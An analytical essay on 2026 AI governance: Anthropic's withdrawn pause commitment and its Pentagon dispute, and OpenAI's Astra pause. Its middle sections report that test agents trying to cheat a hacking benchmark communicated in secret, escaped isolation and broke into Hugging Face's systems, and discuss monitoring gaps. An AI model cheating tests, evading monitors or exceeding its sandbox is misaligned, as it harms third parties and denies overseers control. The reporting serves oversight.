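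They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without becoming more transparent in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as by committing to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or to get the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic currently sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

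Their final view was more favourable, mainly because they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would have lost its influence by doing so. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an open withdrawal to this. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

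The comparison is persuasive if, as Williams and Freund accepted, Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause for long. But a promise can be useful even if nobody expects the company to keep it in the worst case. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests this, because the prospect of having to hold back a model helped the company finish the safeguards.

Other critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund report and largely accept this complaint, adding that Anthropic failed to correct people who took the commitment as binding. The wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) supports them. As late as May 2025, the policy opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the exception appeared only in a footnote.

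Anthropic's account of the change strengthens the complaint. In version 3.0 it wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If Anthropic remembered the promise that way, it was reasonable for outsiders to read it the same way. This also makes the withdrawal a larger change than the footnote suggests.

### The change and Anthropic's growth

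A pause became much more expensive for Anthropic after 2023, when it made the promise as a young company with small revenues. Twelve days before it withdrew the promise, it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By August 2026 it had also signed the huge contracts for computing power that make delays costly, and in November it listed its shares on the stock market.

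The timing does not show that investors or revenue caused the change. Anthropic was under several pressures that February, including a dispute with the US military over its contract, and the reasons it gave were serious enough to persuade independent researchers. But commercial interests probably played some part. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

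The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict nearly the same behaviour. A company will refuse to fall behind whether it fears losing its influence on safety or losing its customers. The predictions would differ if Anthropic had a long lead, since it could then pause without losing its influence but would still give up sales.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported just before the listing that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

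### Amodei's calls to slow down

By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was himself asking the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September around the time the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

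Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now there was plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

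Amodei followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for a federal law. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or other outsiders, and evaluators embedded in the labs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes the two strongest measures. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and the government could block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

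That last power resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023, except that a government would enforce it and it would bind every frontier lab. It would deal with the collective-action problem within the United States, but the thresholds would be just as ambiguous. An official would face the same inconclusive biology tests as Anthropic's staff, and a company might sue over the decision. Such a law would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as requiring the developer to show that its model is safe.

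Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities research to safety work. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models for research on future ones, far less than the 60 days or more he wants the law to require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

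Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. The delay was still a real setback, and Anthropic accepted it less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, though no promise required it to. This weakens the suspicion that the company dropped the pause commitment because it would never slow down alone. It also shows that Anthropic considers some unilateral delays worthwhile, which makes it harder to see why it could not have kept a promise limited to short ones.

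Amodei still opposes a general halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that powerful AI can be made safe and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is sceptical. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to copy its safety practices but also draws them into a faster race, which is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate.

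Critics on the other side accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies the rules are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about the November plan. The accusation has some economic basis, because a company as large as Anthropic can easily pay for audits and embedded evaluators, while a smaller competitor may struggle to pay for them. Limits on the pace of progress could also protect whichever companies are already ahead.

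Several details of the plan count against this. The waiting period would probably set back the leading lab most, because it applies to significantly more capable models. Amodei also supports two things that a company trying to protect itself would normally oppose: companies would remain liable for harm even if they obey the law, and states would be free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

Anthropic's lobbying may have been less favourable to state law than the essay. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from the company. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than no bill at all. A month later, Amodei took a position on state law that Mowshowitz strongly agreed with. Anthropic may have changed its position in between, or it may be willing to accept less in negotiations than its chief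 executive asks for in public.

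## Anthropic's limits on military use

The Responsible Scaling Policy governs Anthropic's own decisions about training and releasing models. The company limits what customers do with its models partly through usage terms, the part of a contract that lists forbidden uses. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop the last two limits in its terms for military work. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business and from every company that supplies the military.

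### Usage terms as a safety instrument

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene, and makes users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards. Its monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, read the department's prompts, or shut down a model it has already delivered.

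Anthropic therefore had to rely on its usage terms for limits that its technology could not enforce. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or a journalist, and it could then have done little except sue or withhold its next model. Such terms still have some force, because officials and contractors who want to do something forbidden have to convince their own lawyers to allow it.

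A large customer may object even to terms that the supplier can't enforce. Officers planning an operation don't want to argue about what a contract means, and a concession to one supplier encourages others to ask for the same. The military also has its own rules on weapons and surveillance, and may see no reason to accept a second set from a company.

The department had nevertheless accepted Anthropic's terms for about two years. These were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. During that time the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

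### The demand, the deadline and the measures

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his policy.

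Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

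Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence.

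The formal designation followed in a letter dated 3 March. It was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that the department would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

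### Who should decide what is lawful and safe

The government argued that the military answers to an elected president and to laws passed by Congress, while nobody elected Anthropic. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes some decisions about war away from people whom voters can remove. Michael also said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, a military would have good reason to object, because it may not have time to call a supplier during an attack.

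Amodei agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But he disputed what Anthropic should have to sell it. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He argued that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. Claude might also collect more about them than the user intended.

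The argument about reliability is the stronger of the two for a supplier to make, because Anthropic has tested Claude more than any customer has and knows a good deal about how it fails. A limit based on reliability should be temporary, since a better model might one day pass the tests. The argument about rights depends less on technical knowledge. Amodei may be right that the law is out of date, but Congress has more authority than a company to fix it. Until Congress does, however, "all lawful uses" includes whatever lawmakers failed to foresee, and Anthropic doesn't need special authority to refuse to take part.

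Both arguments are reasons for the department to buy a different model, but not for the government to punish the company it stops buying from.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws, a 2010 measure against sabotage of military systems and a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures in her case while it continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and judges managing military purchases during a war. The final rulings in the two cases also conflicted.

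| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | 2010 law | 2018 law |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the department, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Evidence of a security risk | No sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models | "Ample support" for the department's conclusion |
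| Chance to respond | None before the measures took effect | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |

Lin relied heavily on what Anthropic could physically do. Michael had first warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude during an operation, but the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that the department tests every new model before using it, and found no reason to think that Anthropic planned to do this. The government had also kept working with the company. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

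The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned about refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. They concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

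The majority's concern about refusals was reasonable, since a company that trains its values into a model can influence an operation without intervening again. But the government's main example in California was weak. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A model that openly refuses a task is also very different from one that someone has secretly sabotaged.

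Lin's account of the motive is also more convincing. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before Michael had written the memo meant to justify it, and in the memo he complained about Anthropic's statements to the press. At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer said the department had needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the department could simply have stopped doing business with the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

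Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In the meantime, the September ruling keeps Claude out of military systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

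### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said the department would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But it also accepted the clause Anthropic had rejected, which allows use for all lawful purposes. In the extracts OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. The department could therefore loosen that limit by changing its own policy.

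OpenAI planned to rely more on technology to enforce its limits. It would run the models in the cloud rather than hand them over, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve employees with security clearances. This could be better than a contract alone, because OpenAI might notice a forbidden use and block it. However, if its safeguards blocked something lawful, the department could cite the clause it had insisted on.

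The arrangement also makes the government's case against Anthropic look weaker. The department signed with OpenAI, which runs its model in the cloud on its own terms and so has more power to interfere with an operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that The Information published. He wrote it on the day Anthropic lost a customer to OpenAI, so it is not a neutral assessment. But OpenAI employees had doubts too. Hundreds of workers at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits before OpenAI announced its agreement. Within days, after criticism from inside and outside the company, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned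 in March and said that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation.

Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief on 13 March, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic against OpenAI's new customer, according to Clearinghouse. The signatories could back Anthropic's right to refuse without opposing all military work, so the brief does not show whether they opposed OpenAI's agreement.

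### What the limits cost

The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 1 per cent of the $30 billion Anthropic had just raised. But the company told the California court that the wider measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

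Anthropic made the estimate of billions while trying to show a court that it needed protection, and the estimate assumes that all the measures would take effect. Lin blocked the broadest ones within a month. The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's growing revenue and higher valuation as evidence that it had suffered little harm, but Lin gave this little weight because much of the growth came after she intervened. The growth isn't evidence that the refusal won Anthropic customers either, since demand for its models was rising anyway. Anthropic may have gained trust among customers and researchers, but neither side quantified this.

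Anthropic held to these limits in the same week that it withdrew its general promise to pause. The limits were narrower than that promise and the revenue directly at stake was modest, so they were probably easier to keep. But Anthropic refused to drop them even though Hegseth had told it before the deadline that he would also try to cut it off from other customers. Its refusal is good evidence that a lab will sometimes give up revenue for a safety limit, but weaker evidence of what a lab would do if the customer accounted for half its sales.

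The department had intended to finish replacing Claude by the end of August but needed until about October, because Claude was built into several systems, according to a BBC report summarised by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) quotes the technology chief of Palantir, a military software supplier, as saying that the change had no operational impact. Palantir runs one of the systems that had used Claude, so he had reason to reassure the department.

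The department now works more with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic has kept its model out of the two uses it objected to, but it has no say in how the department uses the other companies' models. Congress could apply both limits to every supplier by writing them into law.

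## OpenAI's pause in training Astra, August 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within weeks, OpenAI restricted internal work on its next model, Astra, and stopped part of the model's training. These decisions concerned what a lab may do with its own models before anyone else can use them, whereas the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about what a customer may do with a finished model.

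### The July incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave problems from a test called ExploitGym to thousands of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work on a task by themselves. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on keeping the agents away from the internet and from one another.

This isolation failed because the agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained passwords and similar credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

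The agents were trying to cheat on the test, which contained 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

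OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using such a board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in, and connected the two on 20 July.

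The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight. It is understandable in part because hacking tests inevitably set off security alarms, and staff could not run them if they stopped every test that did. But staff had found agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, which is different from an agent hacking its assigned target. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Others in the company had the information, but it did not reach the people who decided to resume.

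OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its improved version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The models customers used therefore had better safeguards than those OpenAI ran in its own research, although the research models were less tested and had fewer restrictions.

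This gap becomes more serious as labs give more of their research to their models. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### What outside investigators could examine

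OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, often after recognising that it was outside their task. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

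The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. It also did not cover the events in training in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but none of the questions concerned the staff's response to it. The August report therefore contains no verdict on OpenAI's oversight.

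OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because the records were far too long for three people to read. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also worried about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future, and admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but any investigator whom a company can decline to invite back faces the same pressure.

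*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a second exercise, which dealt more directly with oversight. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the monitoring system. They could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. They examined how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether agents could disable it, and found several new weaknesses.

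METR and Redwood Research's findings apply only to the system as it stood by 21 July, before OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI has told METR that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The full 61-page report went only to OpenAI.

Members of Congress pressed OpenAI for more information. On 2 September Representative Casar's office (2026) called Altman's answers to an earlier letter "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. A week later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from METR and Redwood. The senator also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's account of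 late May at least partly supports this remark. The company dismissed staff involved in the investigation, which led to a separate dispute.

### The Critical threshold

While OpenAI was still investigating, it tested Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

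On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests and its experts' judgement that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had not shown that Astra was at that level, but it treated the doubt as a reason for stricter controls, as Anthropic had done with biological risks in 2025. This is sensible because tests can easily miss a model's abilities.

Later tests removed the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. In other trials, experts saw it defeat the protections of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

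### Three separate measures

As part of the Astra pause, OpenAI restricted some internal work, halted one kind of training for two weeks, and held back its largest training run for longer.

| Measure | What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions announced on 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical | Gradually; OpenAI still had many jobs on hold on 18 August |
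| Two-week halt | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | To secure the research systems and extend monitoring | Before 18 August |
| Hold on the largest planned run | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | To gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended | 28 August |

Immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. Under the August restrictions, it moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. This gave priority to safety researchers, who had earlier complained that the company refused them computing power.

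The restart of the largest run is harder to assess. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It restarted the run two days later and announced this on 1 September, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not publish the evidence that had satisfied them. If the hold began as soon as OpenAI discovered the attack, it lasted a little under six weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

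### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter controls came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not put a figure on the money or time lost. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the monitored work, but this estimate applies to inference, the computing a model does when it works on a task.

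Suppose a research team runs agents on all 120 of its machines and cannot get any more. If it now needs 20 machines to monitor every 100 that run agents, it has 100 left for experiments, and a batch that used to take ten days takes twelve. After twelve weeks, the team has done only ten weeks' worth of work at the old rate, the same loss as from a complete two-week halt. Over a year, it would lose nearly nine weeks.

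The actual slowdown should be smaller, because training also involves computing that doesn't need this monitoring, and OpenAI found that the overhead varied a great deal between jobs. Still, the example suggests that the halt, which got the headlines, may take away much less computing capacity than the monitoring. A lab under pressure could recover that capacity by monitoring less, and outsiders would find this far harder to notice than a cancelled pause.

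OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, which gives it a chance to stop an attack while it is happening. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once, and if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Staff would therefore need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

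### Astra's release and the cybersecurity business

*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post of 1 September, describes the changes made before the release. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. When testers tried to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still got past the model, OpenAI also relied on separate programs that detect misuse. It added monitoring that can stop Astra if it appears to be doing something unauthorised.

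OpenAI also built a test, modelled on the July incident, that gave agents very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about situations nobody has anticipated, because OpenAI designed the test after studying one particular failure and had been training its models against that kind of behaviour.

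OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra has since gone on general release.

OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient, but did not name the person or committee that had approved the release. Under its framework, that decision belonged to the company's leaders. OpenAI also did not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee when it announced the pause or the restart. The committee may well have been closely involved. If so, OpenAI missed an opportunity to show that its strongest formal check on management works.

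Astra's most advanced hacking abilities went first to a small group of testers, and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. The safety argument for this is strong, since defenders can repair flaws before criminals find them, but releasing the abilities this way can also build a business. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been pushing the company toward cybersecurity. According to the same article, he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August that her time at OpenAI was ending, after eight months in the job.

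The ability that made Astra dangerous is also something OpenAI can sell. The company decides who counts as a trustworthy defender, and it earns more if it accepts more of them. It also has a commercial reason to publicise how well its models hack, so its warnings are a little harder to tell from advertisements. But the pause is poor evidence of a marketing plan, because it delayed the product and drew attention to an embarrassing failure.

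### Whether the framework worked

OpenAI's supporters can point to a rule that the company wrote in 2023 and obeyed in 2026, though this meant a real sacrifice. The company restricted work on Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, before any customer had the model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher there, was proud that "we are erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability.

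Critics say that OpenAI acted only after its models had attacked someone. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, who said the same people had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards "and they didn't do it themselves". He wants outside oversight. Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology argued that limiting access mostly hinders legitimate users, because criminals already use freely available models with similar abilities.

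Both the supporters and Strand have a case, because the measures had different causes. The restrictions of 7 August followed directly from the framework, and OpenAI would probably have introduced them even without the attack. OpenAI described the two-week training halt as a response to the attack, but attributed the wider slowdown to both the attack and the first results on Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long OpenAI would have delayed the largest run if Hugging Face had never been involved.

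A more basic weakness of the framework is that a lab can classify every model correctly and still have an accident like the July attack. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were below that threshold, at least officially. The threshold concerns what a model can do, but the attack also depended on hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries, on weak isolation and on missing monitoring. OpenAI more or less conceded this in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

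Anthropic's reaction was rather complacent. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and in November the company delayed its next model.

### Employee-like access for outside evaluators

Outsiders with enough access might catch such warnings when a lab's own staff miss them. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the argument is sound. The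 main model in the attack was never going to be released, so pre-release tests would not have included it.

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing them early helps attackers. It is harder to justify for findings about management, because a company could use the time to explain them away.

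The programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower than promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another evaluator, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

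Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

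OpenAI has good reasons to limit outsiders' access to trade secrets and to systems that hackers want to break into. But the restrictions on conversation are a serious weakness, given what happened in the summer. In May an internal team knew about the message board, but the leaders who needed to know did not. An evaluator who could read ordinary messages or talk freely to staff might have found out and told them. One who needs the company's approval for each conversation is much less likely to do so, and an employee with bad news may not want the company involved at all.

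Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*), so the broader arrangement is at least possible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He hopes it will be a first step towards doing so. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so its readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

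## Employees who object: open letters, resignations and the 2026 dismissals

OpenAI tried to control what its employees told outsiders long before it drew up rules for embedded evaluators. Until May 2024, its exit agreement forbade departing staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

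The news site Vox revealed the terms the week Jan Leike resigned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that would also reflect poorly on his oversight. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. In August, according to CapEdge, Altman said the company had removed both the ban on criticism and the power to cancel vested shares.

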